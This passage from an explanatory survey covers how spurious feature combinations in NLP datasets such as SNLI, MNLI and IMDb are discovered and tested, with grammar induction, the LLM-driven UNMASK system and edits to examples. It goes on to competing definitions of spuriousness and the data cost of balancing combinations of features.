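3. Treat each complete subtree, meaning a symbol and everything below it down to the words, as a yes-or-no feature.
4. Rank these features by their mutual information with the label.
5. Group high-ranking subtrees that have the same top symbol and the same most common label. A group is present when any of its subtrees is.

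Leaving out the labels gives each symbol the same meaning in every class. For example, one symbol always produces pairs of verbs, but it produces "stand/sits" more often in contradictions and "walk/walking" more often in entailments.

Mutual information depends on both how common a pattern is and how well it predicts the label. Subject antonyms occur in 2% of the SNLI sample but provide about 0.021 bits about the label, if the remaining labels split evenly. A pattern in which the hypothesis adds or substitutes "the" occurs in 24% of the sample, but only 39% of these examples are contradictions, so it provides about 0.003 bits.

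In the IMDb dataset of film reviews, a single symbol produced most of the ratings that reviewers wrote in their texts. Ratings such as "4/10" appeared in 429 reviews, 97% of them negative, and ratings such as "10/10" in 486 reviews, 99% of them positive. The same symbol produced letter grades and star ratings, which a search for "4/10" would miss. Other groups contained the names of actors and directors, or phrases about a film's length, which appeared in negative reviews 77% of the time.

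### Parsing two sentences at once

For sentence pairs, Friedman and colleagues use a synchronous grammar, which produces both sentences from one tree. Each leaf holds either a word from each sentence, such as "man/woman", or a word from only one, such as "–/tall" for an adjective that appears only in the second sentence. Each aligned pair is a conjunction with a condition on position, and grouping pairs joins these conjunctions with OR.

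Of the 1,945 SNLI examples with added adjectives, 72% were labeled "neutral", and of the 1,326 with repeated verbs such as "walking/walking", 68% were labeled "entailment". The grammar thus found several of the annotators' habits without anyone listing them first.

Searching with grammars takes a lot of computing time. Parsing time is proportional to m³ for a sentence of length m and to m³n³ for a pair with lengths m and n, so doubling both lengths makes parsing a pair 64 times slower. Friedman and colleagues only used pairs with mn below 225, such as two sentences of 14 words. This excluded about 20% of SNLI and 30% of QQP. Inducing a grammar from about 65,000 pairs and parsing the data still took 12 to 24 hours on four graphics cards.

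A single tree also suits some data better than others. SNLI hypotheses often follow the structure of their premises, but two sentences that express the same idea very differently may have no sensible alignment.

### Does BERT use these patterns?

Friedman and colleagues trained BERT on the same SNLI sample. For each pattern, they then split the validation examples containing it into those with the pattern's usual label and those with a different one. When the subjects of the two sentences were antonyms, BERT classified 96.9% of the contradictions correctly but only 61.5% of the other examples, a gap of 35 points. The gap was 14 points when the same words could appear anywhere in the two sentences, and 4 points when only the hypothesis word had to appear.

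The 61.5% probably comes from about 26 examples, because the training set has only 108 exceptions to the pattern and the validation set is a quarter as large. Exceptions may also be harder or more often mislabeled than other examples.

Editing examples avoids some of these problems. In one test, Friedman and colleagues started with a premise about two black dogs on a beach and a hypothesis about the dogs playing with a ball, then changed "ball" to "white ball". The colours describe different things, so the pair should be neutral. On 71% of the 281 examples edited this way, BERT classified the original correctly but switched to "contradiction" for at least one edited version. Adding an adjective such as "sad" to the subject of a contradiction led it to answer "neutral" for 46% of 1,470 examples. Replacing the subject with a more general word, such as "person" for "man", led it to answer "entailment"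 for 22% of 389. An example counts as a failure if BERT gets any of its edited versions wrong, so these rates depend partly on how many versions each example has.

A smaller test shows that BERT responds to the combination and not just to one of the words. The premise and the hypothesis both describe a dog running down a path, and the only differences are two added adjectives:

| "White" describes the path in the premise | "Black" describes the dog in the hypothesis | Correct label | BERT |
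|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | entailment | entailment |
| no | yes | neutral | neutral |
| yes | yes | neutral | contradiction |

BERT made this mistake in nine of ten such examples and classified all 40 control versions correctly. It apparently learned to associate opposite adjectives with "contradiction" wherever they appear, which is closer to a flat word pair than to the aligned pattern the grammar found. The grammar helped find the pattern, but only the edits showed which version BERT had learned.

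Friedman and colleagues then tried two training methods meant to reduce reliance on shortcuts. JTT repeats the training examples that a weak model got wrong, and needs no list of patterns. DRiFt gives more weight to examples that a simple model gets wrong, in this case a model that sees only which grammar rules appear in each tree. The paper's abstract reports better worst-group accuracy, but the figures are error rates on the edited examples:

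| Training | More general subject | Opposite adjectives | Added adjective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 21.8% | 71.1% | 45.6% |
| JTT | 21.5% | 69.7% | 39.3% |
| DRiFt | 13.0% | 68.7% | 29.4% |

DRiFt helped with two of the patterns but hardly at all with opposite adjectives, where the difference was smaller than the variation between training runs. Friedman and colleagues suggest that the training data has too few exceptions to learn from and that collecting more may be the best remedy.

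### Patterns proposed by a language model

A language model can propose patterns without a grammar. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) describes a system that does this and then tests the proposals. The system gave GPT-4o 5,000 MNLI examples without labels, in batches of 40, and asked for up to five surface patterns per batch that shouldn't matter for the task. This produced 625 candidates.

Each candidate includes a line of Python code that returns true or false for any example. It might return true when the two sentences share more than two words, or when the hypothesis is over 1.5 times as long as the premise. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checked the code against the description, and GPT-4o rewrote faulty lines. Running code is more reliable than asking a language model whether a pattern is present. In a separate test, Qwen3-32B's answers matched the code's 99.5% of the time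 for simple patterns but only 84.8% for patterns with AND or a negation.

Removing duplicates and broken code left 172 candidates. Ravuru and Srivastava tested each against all three labels with Fisher's exact test, using the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to limit the expected share of false alarms among the accepted patterns to 5%. Accepted patterns had to pass again on a held-out 30% of the examples and raise the odds of a label by a factor of at least 1.5. They kept the ten remaining patterns with the best average of strength, frequency and precision.

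That makes 516 tests, compared with 392 million for all pairs of SNLI words. The correction only needs to cover these 516 tests because GPT-4o chose the candidates without seeing the labels. But GPT-4o can often infer a label from the text, and it has probably seen papers about MNLI's known biases. Its proposals of negation and word overlap are therefore weak evidence of how well it would find unknown patterns in a new dataset.

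To test whether a trained model uses a pattern, GPT-4o edits examples until the code returns false, while trying to preserve the correct label. Qwen3-32B labels the edited text without being told the original label, and the system rejects the edit if the two labels differ. In a human audit, 45 of 50 accepted MNLI edits had kept their original label. A pattern counts as used if the edits lower the trained model's probability for the associated label by more than three percentage points on average, with a p-value below 0.01.

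By this standard, BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa used six. Ravuru and Srivastava chose these older models because earlier work had established some of their shortcuts. On two sentiment datasets, none of the 13 patterns they could test met the standard. Most of these patterns were words like "excellent". The edits had to preserve the sentiment, so the models could still recognise it from the new wording.

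### Does UNMASK find combinations?

UNMASK can find combinations but doesn't search for them systematically. The prompt specifies "atomic" patterns, although one pattern may contain several conditions if they describe a single surface phenomenon. Five of the ten MNLI patterns combine a condition on the premise with one on the hypothesis. All five are associated with "contradiction", as is the single-sentence negation pattern in the first row. An odds ratio of 5 means that the odds of a contradiction are five times as high with the pattern as without it.

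| Pattern | Odds ratio | Edited examples | Used by BERT | Used by RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation in the hypothesis | 2.86 | 421 | yes | yes |
| "Never", "nothing" or similar in exactly one sentence | 5.58 | 152 | yes | yes |
| "Is", "are", "was" or "there" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | 5.39 | 78 | yes | no |
| "And", "but" or "however" in the premise, "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | 3.35 | 75 | yes | no |
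| "All", "never" or similar in both sentences, but a negative one in only one of them | 8.05 | 47 | yes | no |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | 10.01 | 27 | no | no |

RoBERTa failed the test for the last four patterns, all of which need a word in each sentence. Ravuru and Srivastava describe it as immune to three of them. But these four have the fewest edited examples, so the tests could easily miss an effect. For the last pattern, BERT's probability for "contradiction" fell by 7.4 points on average, more than for two of the patterns that passed.

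A larger problem is that UNMASK tests whether each pattern predicts the label but doesn't compare the pattern with its parts. The third pattern may predict contradictions only because "no" does, since a great many premises contain "is" or "are". The problem is even clearer in a pattern from the IMDb reviews, which is supposed to require "favorite" and a negative word. The code also accepts the letters "no" inside another word, such as "know". Nearly every review of that length contains those letters, so the combination amounts to the single word "favorite".

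The edits don't solve this problem. Removing either half of a conjunction makes the code return false, so a model that relies only on "no" would still appear to use the whole combination. GPT-4o also removes several patterns at once when they occur together. Testing a combination properly would require editing each half separately and then both, as in the example with the dog and the path.

The second pattern in the table is technically a parity, although its description misleadingly suggests that the words are in both sentences. But words like "nothing" are rare, so the two sentences seldom both contain one, and "exactly one sentence" is almost the same as "at least one sentence". Single words can therefore reveal a parity like this. UNMASK could find a parity of common features only if GPT-4o happened to propose one.

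Ravuru and Srivastava also used the patterns to retrain the models. With BERT, the best method raised accuracy from 52.4% to 65.0% on HANS, a test set where word overlap is misleading. Patterns from UNMASK gave 63.8%, compared with 60.5% for single words chosen by their association with the label. Patterns that span both sentences may therefore help, but the single-word figure comes from one training run, and the UNMASK runs varied by about four points.

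On CivilComments, a collection of online comments labeled for toxicity, retraining BERT's last layer on groups defined by the patterns raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%. Ravuru and Srivastava cite 70.1% for the same method with hand-labeled groups. The patterns here were mostly lists of words about religion, race or sexual orientation, so this result provides little evidence about feature combinations.

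### What the two searches can miss

| | Grammar induction | UNMASK |
|---|---|---|
| Can express | aligned words and phrases, additions and deletions | anything a short line of code can compute, such as counts, lengths and AND |
| Struggles with | counts, lengths and words far apart in the tree | grammatical roles, topic and style |
| Cost | 12 to 24 hours on four graphics cards for short sentence pairs | about $9.54 in model fees, $6.89 of it for writing edits |
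| Likely errors | wrong alignments, and no significance threshold for the ranking | patterns nobody proposed, and code that doesn't match its description |

If the grammar search finds nothing, then no complete subtree in the trees it chose strongly predicts the label, because the search scores all of them. UNMASK scores only patterns that a language model generated, so it can miss others. On one part of RewardBench2, a dataset of preferred and rejected chatbot answers, none of 95 candidates passed the screening, and Ravuru and Srivastava note that this can't show whether the data is free of surface patterns.

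The choice of language model also affects the result. In a repeat of the MNLI search, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b proposed nine of GPT-4o's ten patterns, but its top ten left out two of the patterns that span both sentences.

### Other discovery methods from 2025 and 2026

Several recent methods look for one predictive property at a time. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) trains a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each text with a few active features from a long list. It then selects features that predict an outcome, such as clicks on a headline, and asks a language model to describe each one. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) follows this approach to find cues that a text is AI-written. Selecting individually predictive features would discard any that predict the outcome only through a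 parity with other features. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) doesn't filter its features this way, so they would remain available for a later search over pairs.

Other methods give the language model each text's group so it can look for contrasts directly. In *Causal Inference on Outcomes Learned from Text* (2025), a model proposes themes that differ between two groups, and a person scores held-out texts for these themes before learning which group each text belongs to. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) compares the outputs of two models and tests whether each proposed difference helps a judge identify which model wrote a new text. Held-out texts are essential because a model given the groups can propose themes that fit those texts by chance.

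Datasets with planted patterns show how much these methods miss. *HypoBench* (Liu, Huang et al., 2025) includes conjunctions among its planted patterns, such as admitting only students who have an A in maths and at least one publication. The best model found 93.8% of the planted patterns in the simplest datasets, but this fell to 38.8% as difficulty increased. Noisy labels and irrelevant features also added to the difficulty, so combinations explain only part of the drop.

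*Searching for What Matters* (2026) planted 351 effects in tables with 53 to 65 columns and at least a million rows. In some of these effects, a variable raises the outcome in one group and lowers it in another. Such an effect is a parity if the groups are equally large and the variable's influence is equally strong in both. The paper's agent, HypAgent, achieved an F1 score of 0.49, compared with 0.35 for Claude Code, the best alternative. F1 combines the accuracy of an agent's proposals with the share of effects it found. HypAgent missed 172 effects, and for 119 of them it found a relevant variable but described its effect wrongly.

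HypAgent first screens each variable by how much of the unexplained outcome it accounts for alone, and tests for interactions only with variables that pass. It would therefore discard both variables in an exact parity, as a greedy decision tree would. Screening pairs from the start would avoid this, and a table with 65 columns has only 2,080 pairs.

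## Telling a spurious combination from the task itself

If a model can learn a task from a dataset, some combination of features in that dataset must predict the label. A search for predictive combinations will therefore find those that define the task as well as the spurious ones. In VQA v2, the word "sport" in the question and a racket in the photograph together predict the answer "tennis", but so do the features that make the scene a game of tennis.

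You can't tell from a correlation's strength whether it is spurious or part of the task. *FiLoRA* (2026) reports that in RAVDESS, a set of recordings of actors expressing emotions, facial expressions and irrelevant details of visual appearance had about the same mutual information with the emotion.

### What people mean by "spurious"

Schwartz and Stanovsky find three definitions in research on language:

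- A feature goes with a label for no apparent reason, as "cat" goes with "contradiction" in SNLI.
- A feature works for some examples but fails in new contexts.
- Any correlation between a single word and a label is spurious, as Gardner and colleagues propose.

These definitions classify "amazing" in film reviews differently, because it is a genuine sign of praise but not a reliable one. Schwartz and Stanovsky also point out that the first two definitions require judgement. People may disagree about whether "not" is a genuine sign of a contradiction, or about how often a feature has to fail before it counts as spurious.

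In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that isn't causal. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, surveyed 287 machine learning papers and found only 12 that used a causal definition. Far more judged correlations by whether they generalise (126 papers), are relevant to the task (104), are harmful (80) or would be used by a human (53). Some papers used more than one of these criteria.

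Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness often reflects what developers or users want and is rarely a property of the data itself. They also note that no correlation holds in every possible dataset, so saying that one "doesn't generalise" means little until someone specifies where the model should work. Defining a combination as spurious if it fails in the situations the model is meant for avoids this problem, but the training data may not include those situations.

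### Balancing until nothing is left

Schwartz and Stanovsky describe an arms race between datasets and models. Curators remove examples that a model solves easily, and larger models then do well on what remains. Early models scored 59% on SWAG and 47% on HellaSWAG, two tests of common sense, but later ones reached 86% and 93%. They attribute this to models learning subtler correlations. But scores would also rise if the later models were better at the task itself, and these scores can't distinguish the two explanations.

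They argue that balancing too little leaves shortcuts, because context can reverse the meaning of a phrase as easily as that of a word. Schwartz and Stanovsky apply this to any combination of features, so balancing single words, or even pairs, is never enough. But balancing too much can remove the task. They show this with XOR:

| A | B | Original label | Label of added copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
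| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The original four examples have single-feature balance. Adding the copies balances the pair as well, and then no model can do better than chance.

However, the added copies all have the wrong label for XOR, so a curator who added only correctly labeled examples could not produce this dataset. In a real task, the curator might balance the pair by adding a context that reverses the label, as sarcasm does in reviews, but the pair and the context together would still determine the label. The task disappears from the table only because the copies have the same inputs as the originals.

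Schwartz and Stanovsky then generalise from this example. They say that if n is the length of the longest document in a dataset, balancing every combination of up to n features leaves no learnable signal "by definition".

Whether this is true depends on the features. Suppose they are words, without their positions, and no document contains more than n different words. Documents containing a given set of n words then contain no others, so documents with exactly those words must be split evenly between the labels. Now take any n − 1 words. Some documents containing them may also contain one more word, but those are evenly split, so documents with only the n − 1 words must be too. Repeating this step down to single words shows that knowing which words a document contains never helps predict its label.

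Word order could still predict the label. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same words, so a dataset of these two texts can be balanced for every combination of words even if the label depends on who bites. To rule this out, the features have to record each word's position. The same argument then shows that every distinct text occurs equally often with every label, so there is nothing left to learn.

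Few curators could get that far, because most texts in a real dataset occur once, with one label. Balancing them would require adding wrong labels or removing everything. The argument is therefore correct for features with positions, but it has little bearing on balancing pairs or triples.

Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether there is a "sweet spot" where the shortcuts are gone but the task remains. One can exist when the task has a higher order than the shortcuts. If the label is a parity of three features and an irrelevant pair also predicts it, balancing all pairs can remove the shortcut without harming the task. If the task is a parity of two features and the shortcut is a parity of three, balancing all triples removes both the shortcut and the task. To keep the task, the curator would have to balance only the spurious triple, which requires knowing that it is spurious.

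### Should a model have defaults?

Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that datasets should be fully balanced. Writers leave much unsaid, so readers rely on defaults. With no other context, the sensible answer in 2022 to "Who is the president of the U.S.?" was Joe Biden. The answer was Donald Trump if the context was the year 2019, and Josiah Bartlet if it was the first season of *The West Wing*. Balancing a dataset to remove the link between Biden and the presidency would leave a model without the default.

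But balancing a dataset need not remove what the model learns about particular contexts. Schwartz and Stanovsky acknowledge that a dataset could balance the general link between "president" and "Biden" and still teach that Biden was president in 2022. The two words would then predict nothing as a pair, but would still be predictive when combined with the year. The model would lose only its answer to questions that don't mention a year.

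Schwartz and Stanovsky think a model should often guess in such cases, but they also recommend letting models abstain or ask for more information. They gave RoBERTa, trained on film reviews, the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought". It predicted a positive review with 99.99% confidence, although the surprise could have been pleasant or unpleasant. They leave open the question of when a guess is reasonable, except for social biases, where they want to discourage models from having any default.

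A useful default has to give way when the context makes it wrong. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, notes that language models often ignore context that conflicts with what they learned in pretraining. A common test puts a false statement before a question. One example, from *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026), is "The capital of France is London". A model may be right to ignore that statement. Changing the year in the question about the president would better test whether defaults give way, because the usual answer would then be wrong.

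### Predicting the label without affecting it

Eisenstein objects to treating every single-word correlation as spurious, using the sentences "The pizza was amazing" and "The movie was amazing" as an example. If reviewers like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" predict a positive label. But changing the subject usually doesn't change the sentiment, while changing the adjective can reverse it.

In his toy grammar, each sentence also has a subject before the verb phrase and the adjective. The subject is pizza or sushi, and a number α between −1 and 1 controls how it goes with the sentiment:

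p(pizza, +) = p(sushi, −) = (1 + α)/4

p(pizza, −) = p(sushi, +) = (1 − α)/4

With α = 0.6, 80% of the sentences about pizza are positive. But in the grammar's causal model, the sentiment depends only on the verb phrase and the adjective, so replacing "pizza" with "sushi" never changes it. Eisenstein calls the label counterfactually invariant to the subject.

Let β₊ be the share of positive sentences with a plain verb phrase, such as "was delicious" rather than "wasn't disappointing", and β₋ the share of negative sentences with one. Single features can then predict the sentiment for three separate reasons:

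- The subject predicts it if α isn't 0.
- The verb phrase predicts it if β₊ and β₋ differ.
- The adjective predicts it if β₊ and 1 − β₋ differ.

Only the subject's correlation is spurious in the causal sense. Predicting the label and affecting it are separate properties, and every combination of the two is possible:

| | Changing it never changes the sentiment | Changing it can change the sentiment |
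|---|---|---|
| **Predicts the sentiment alone** | "pizza", if reviewers like pizza | "delicious", if negation is rare |
| **Doesn't predict it alone** | "pizza", if α = 0 | "delicious", if writers negate half of all sentences |

Gardner and colleagues are right that a model shouldn't rely on "delicious" alone, since it would fail wherever negation is common. Eisenstein argues that the label's correlation with "delicious" is less dangerous than its correlation with "pizza", because a different group of reviewers may dislike pizza but is unlikely to use "delicious" as a criticism.

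The same distinction applies to combinations. Suppose a review is positive exactly when it mentions either pizza or Friday, but not both. If all four combinations are equally common, the label counts match those for "not" and "good" in the four short reviews. Yet changing "Friday" to "Monday" wouldn't change what the reviewer thought of the food. Once combinations count, single-feature correlation is neither necessary nor sufficient for a spurious correlation in the causal sense, whereas Eisenstein describes it as necessary but not sufficient.

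Many researchers worry when a negation word predicts a label, but not when an adjective does. Eisenstein's causal model provides no reason to treat them differently, because both affect the sentiment in the toy grammar. He concludes that spuriousness can't be meaningfully defined without knowledge of the task.

### Necessary and sufficient features

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, turn the effect of a feature into two probabilities. For a feature X with value x and a label y, they ask what would happen to the label if someone changed X and left the rest of the text alone:

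PN = p(the label would stop being y if X changed, given X = x and label y)

PS = p(the label would become y if X were x, given X ≠ x and a label other than y)

The probability of necessity (PN) and the probability of sufficiency (PS) are both averaged over the contexts in which the feature occurs. A director's name in a film review has low values for both, because changing it rarely affects the sentiment. Joshi and colleagues call such features irrelevant. They call a feature necessary if it has high PN but low PS, as "not" often does in an SNLI-style hypothesis. Removing "not" can undo a contradiction, but adding it to an arbitrary hypothesis may not create one.

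They define the spuriousness of a feature as 1 − PS, and admit that this makes nearly every word somewhat spurious. The definition also has a surprising consequence for parities. Here are the values for feature A and the label +, if all combinations of the features are equally common:

| When the label is + | PN of A | PS of A |
|---|---|---|
| A and B are both present | 1 | 0.5 |
| Exactly one of A and B is present | 1 | 1 |
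| B is present, whatever A is | 0 | 0 |

For the parity, adding A to a negative example without it always makes the label positive, so PS is 1 and the spuriousness is 0. But A alone doesn't predict the label, because adding it to a positive example makes the label negative. PS is calculated only from examples that aren't already positive, so it leaves out those cases. A high PS therefore doesn't mean that a feature is enough to predict the label, although a high PN is still a good reason not to remove the feature.

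Measuring either probability requires new labels. Joshi and colleagues suggest having a language model fill in a replacement and people label the result, but the measured probability depends on the replacements. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor". Replacing a word with "teacher", "liked" or "guard" changes the label, but replacing "the actor" with "an actor" doesn't.

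### A feature that balancing didn't remove

Joshi and colleagues tested what a network does with a necessary feature after balancing. They trained LSTMs on two tasks using generated sequences of ten symbols. In the first, the label was 1 if the first two symbols were identical, so a "2" elsewhere in the sequence was irrelevant. In the second, the label was 1 if either the first two symbols were identical or the sequence contained a "2", but not both (XOR), so removing the "2" flips the label.

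They varied how strongly "2" correlated with the label, then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier for recovering a feature from a network's internal representation. When "2" was irrelevant to the task, it became harder to recover as the correlation weakened. In the XOR task, it stayed easy to recover even when it was independent of the label, because the network needed it to work out the answer.

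They found a similar difference with RoBERTa on MNLI. Their irrelevant feature was "!!", which they added to some hypotheses so that it usually went with "neutral". Their necessary feature was a high overlap between the words of the two sentences. The table shows compression, a measure of how easily a probe can recover the feature (higher is easier):

| Training | Word overlap | "!!" |
|---|---|---|
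| Ordinary | 3.5 | 47.6 |
| Balanced by dropping examples | 3.6 | 10.2 |
| Product of experts | 4.2 | 42.9 |
| Debiased focal loss | 3.9 | 48.5 |

The last two methods give less weight to examples that a biased model can already solve. Dropping examples made "!!" much harder to recover, but the other two had little effect. None of the three made word overlap harder to recover. Finding a feature with a probe after balancing therefore doesn't prove that balancing failed, since the model may need the feature for the task.

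Joshi and colleagues also removed features from RoBERTa's representation by repeatedly deleting the directions that a linear probe used. Removing word overlap greatly reduced accuracy on high-overlap examples that weren't entailments, while removing "!!" had little effect. Deleting word overlap probably also deleted combinations that the model needed.

It is harder to test whether a model relies too much on a necessary feature, because the feature has to stay the same while the label and something else in the text change. RoBERTa correctly classified 93.6% of the non-entailment examples with high word overlap in MNLI, but only 56.2% of those in HANS. The HANS examples also require it to understand constructions that are rare in MNLI, such as the passive, so the lower score may not be due to word overlap alone.

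### Two explanations for the same data

Even unlimited data may not show which feature to keep. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with a label and two features, shape and colour. Shape agrees with the label in 75% of examples and colour in 85%, and their errors are independent. The data come from two equally large environments, such as two hospitals or two years, but nobody has recorded which examples came from which.

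In one explanation, shape has the same relation to the label everywhere and colour varies. In the other, colour is stable and shape varies:

| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shape is stable** | | | |
| Shape agrees with label | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Colour agrees with label | 80% | 90% | 85% |
| **Colour is stable** | | | |
| Shape agrees with label | 80% | 70% | 75% |
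| Colour agrees with label | 85% | 85% | 85% |

Both explanations produce the same frequency of every combination of shape, colour and label in the combined dataset. Lin and colleagues prove more generally that a mixture of environments with spurious features always has another explanation in which different features are stable, so no statistic computed from the mixture alone can show which explanation is correct.

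The proof also applies to combinations, since a combination can be treated as a feature. "Shape" could stand for the parity of "not" and "good", and "colour" for the parity of "pizza" and "Friday".

Lin and colleagues built both cases from handwritten digits. In testing, they reversed the unstable feature so that it agreed with the label only 10% of the time:

| Method | Test accuracy, shape stable | Test accuracy, colour stable |
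|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from failures | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM, with known environments | 66.4% | 84.7% |

Learning from failures gives more weight to examples that a biased model gets wrong, and EIIL estimates the environments. Each method works only when its assumption about the shortcut is correct. IRM (invariant risk minimisation) looks for features that predict the label the same way in every environment. It did well in both cases because it had environment labels for the training examples.

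Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, proves a simple version of the same limit. Suppose one feature is the task, another is a shortcut, and they disagree on some inputs. Swapping their roles would change the correct label of every one of these inputs but not the inputs themselves. Any classifier's accuracies on these inputs under the two explanations therefore add up to 100%, so a classifier that gets 90% right under one would get 10% right under the other.

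### Information that can settle the question

Sometimes the definition of the task is enough to identify a spurious combination, without any new data. If the task is to judge a reviewer's opinion of a film, the names of its actors shouldn't change the answer, alone or in combination, even if they help predict it. The definition doesn't help with a combination that nobody can interpret, and people may disagree about the definition itself. In an ImageNet photograph that Bell and Wang describe, an angler holds a fish, and the only correct label is "tench". The angler is irrelevant to that label but relevant to someone describing the photograph.

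Edits provide new evidence because someone who knows the task labels the edited examples. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) distinguishes invariance tests, which change something that shouldn't matter, from sensitivity tests, which make the smallest change that should flip the label. Editing two features separately and together, as with the dog and the path, can also show whether the correct label depends on the pair. Removing the racket from a photograph of a tennis match, for example, doesn't make "tennis" the wrong answer.

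Wrong labels on edited examples can undo this. An automatic check may accept edits that accidentally changed the correct answer, and Alavi calculates how many of these bad edits a simplified linear model can tolerate. If the core feature agrees with the label 90% of the time and one unedited shortcut agrees 80% of the time, the model still handles examples where the shortcut points to the wrong label as long as fewer than 12.5% of the accepted edits are bad. With two such unedited shortcuts, the model fails on examples where both point to the wrong label, even if every edit is good.

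Data from known environments can distinguish between Lin and colleagues' two explanations, provided that the spurious features relate to the label differently across those environments. In *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) prove for a linear model that if this relationship is identical in every environment, no amount of data is enough to identify the stable features. A few environments that differ widely in this relationship can therefore be more useful than many similar ones.

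One of their conditions that guarantees success requires more environments than independent spurious directions. If each pair of features counted as a direction, 1,000 features could require about 500,000 environments. This is only a rough analogy because the theory assumes normally distributed features. Fewer environments can also be enough when the spurious features vary in a simple way. Still, the result suggests that data from a few hospitals or websites won't be enough to determine whether each pair is spurious.

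Their experiments on real photographs are less informative about environments. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy with IRM rose from 74% to 86% in the setting they call more diverse, but that setting also removed the shared link between birds and backgrounds. Ordinary training improved more, from 68% to 84%.

Searching for the stable features can also take too long. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) proves that deciding whether any useful set of features has the same linear relation to the outcome in two environments is NP-hard. No known algorithm can therefore solve every case efficiently, although cases with helpful structure may be easy.

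A feature that varies between environments isn't always worth dropping. In an example from Gu and colleagues, the background matches the animal (grass for cows, sand for camels) in 95% of photographs in one environment and 70% in another. Ignoring the background is safer if the match might reverse where people will use the model, but it reduces accuracy if the match still holds there more than half the time.

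A correlation that is the same everywhere may still be a shortcut. For example, a chest drain might look like a stable sign of a collapsed lung in X-rays from many hospitals. But it wouldn't help a model meant to find collapsed lungs before treatment, because those patients don't have a drain yet.

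## What balancing over combinations costs in data

A curator who knows which features are irrelevant to a task may want to balance every combination of them, but the number of combinations grows quickly. There are C(d, k) ways to choose k features out of d, and each choice divides the data into 2ᵏ cells, so k-way balance involves

C(d, k) · 2ᵏ

cells. The table gives the numbers for the 3,866 words that Serrano and colleagues balanced one at a time in SNLI, which has 549,367 training examples:

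| Order | Groups of words | Cells |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,866 | 7,732 |
| 2 | 7.5 million | 29.9 million |
| 3 | 9.6 billion | 77 billion |

Pairs of features alone produce 54 times as many cells as there are examples. This ratio overstates how hard the cells are to fill, because each example belongs to one cell for every pair and so counts toward 7.5 million cells at once.

A fairer count compares equations with unknowns. With two labels, k-way balance requires that the labels be balanced overall and that no parity of one to k features correlate with the label. This gives

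1 + C(d, 1) + … + C(d, k)

equations, and three labels double the number. For pairs of SNLI words there are 14.9 million equations, and the unknowns are the 549,367 weights. With so many more equations than unknowns, the only solution is usually to set every weight to zero. Pairs that never occur together add no equation of their own, but even if nine pairs in ten dropped out, about 1.5 million equations would remain. Balancing single words takes only 7,734.

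### Cells that no weights can balance

Suppose "violin" and "beach" occur together in just one SNLI example. That cell has only one label, so the equation holds only if the example gets zero weight, which amounts to deleting it. The same is true of every example in a cell that lacks one of the three labels.

Serrano and colleagues had to drop only three words for this reason, but rare pairs are far more common than rare words. Suppose each example has 190 pairs of words, the estimate used earlier for SNLI, and each pair independently has a 1% chance of lacking one of the labels. Then only 15% of examples would have no such pair (0.99¹⁹⁰ ≈ 0.15). Deleting the other 85% would leave more pairs without one of their labels, so the curator would have to delete more examples.

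Some one-label cells are also the task itself, like all four cells for "not" and "good" in the four short reviews.

An empty cell has no labels to balance, so it doesn't violate the definition. But the data contain no information about the correct label for examples in that cell, and a model may be given such examples in use.

### Effective sample size

Even when suitable weights exist, unequal weights waste data. Ben-Michael, Feller and Hartman (2021), in *Multilevel calibration weighting for survey data*, measure the loss with the effective sample size, a standard quantity in survey research:

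n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

Averages from the weighted data are roughly as noisy as averages from n_eff equally weighted examples. The value of n_eff is n if all n weights are equal and 1 if one example has all the weight.

For example, suppose a spurious feature agrees with the label in 9,500 of 10,000 examples. To equalise this 95/5 split, each of the 500 exceptions needs a weight of 19. The weights then sum to 19,000 and their squares to 9,500 + 500 · 361 = 190,000, so

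n_eff = 19,000² / 190,000 = 1,900

which is 19% of the sample. In general, equalising a split with shares p and 1 − p leaves 4p(1 − p) of the sample.

If three features each agree with the label 95% of the time and their errors are independent, their weights multiply. An example where all three disagree with the label needs a weight of 19³, or 6,859. The effective sample size shrinks to 19% of the data for each feature, so balancing all three leaves 0.19³, or about 0.7%, which is 69 examples out of 10,000.

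The word "nobody" in SNLI is a more extreme case. It appears in 2,381 examples, and 2,368 of them are contradictions. Balancing has to give the other 13 more total weight than the contradictions, which reduces the effective size of the 2,381 examples to at most 29.

### Subsampling, reweighting or collecting

Instead of reweighting, a curator can drop examples until the cells are equal, or collect new ones for the small cells. With the same 10,000 examples, the options compare as follows:

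| | One feature | Three features |
|---|---|---|
| Subsampling: examples left | 1,000 | 10 |
| Reweighting: effective sample size | 1,900 | 69 |
| Collecting only what is missing: new examples for a balanced 10,000 | 4,500 | about 7,300 |
| Collecting as before: examples to look through for a balanced 10,000 | 100,000 | 10 million |

Collecting more examples is by far the best option when you can request a particular kind, such as a photograph of a cow on sand. If you can only draw more from the same source, you have to wait for the rarest cell, which here turns up once in 8,000 draws.

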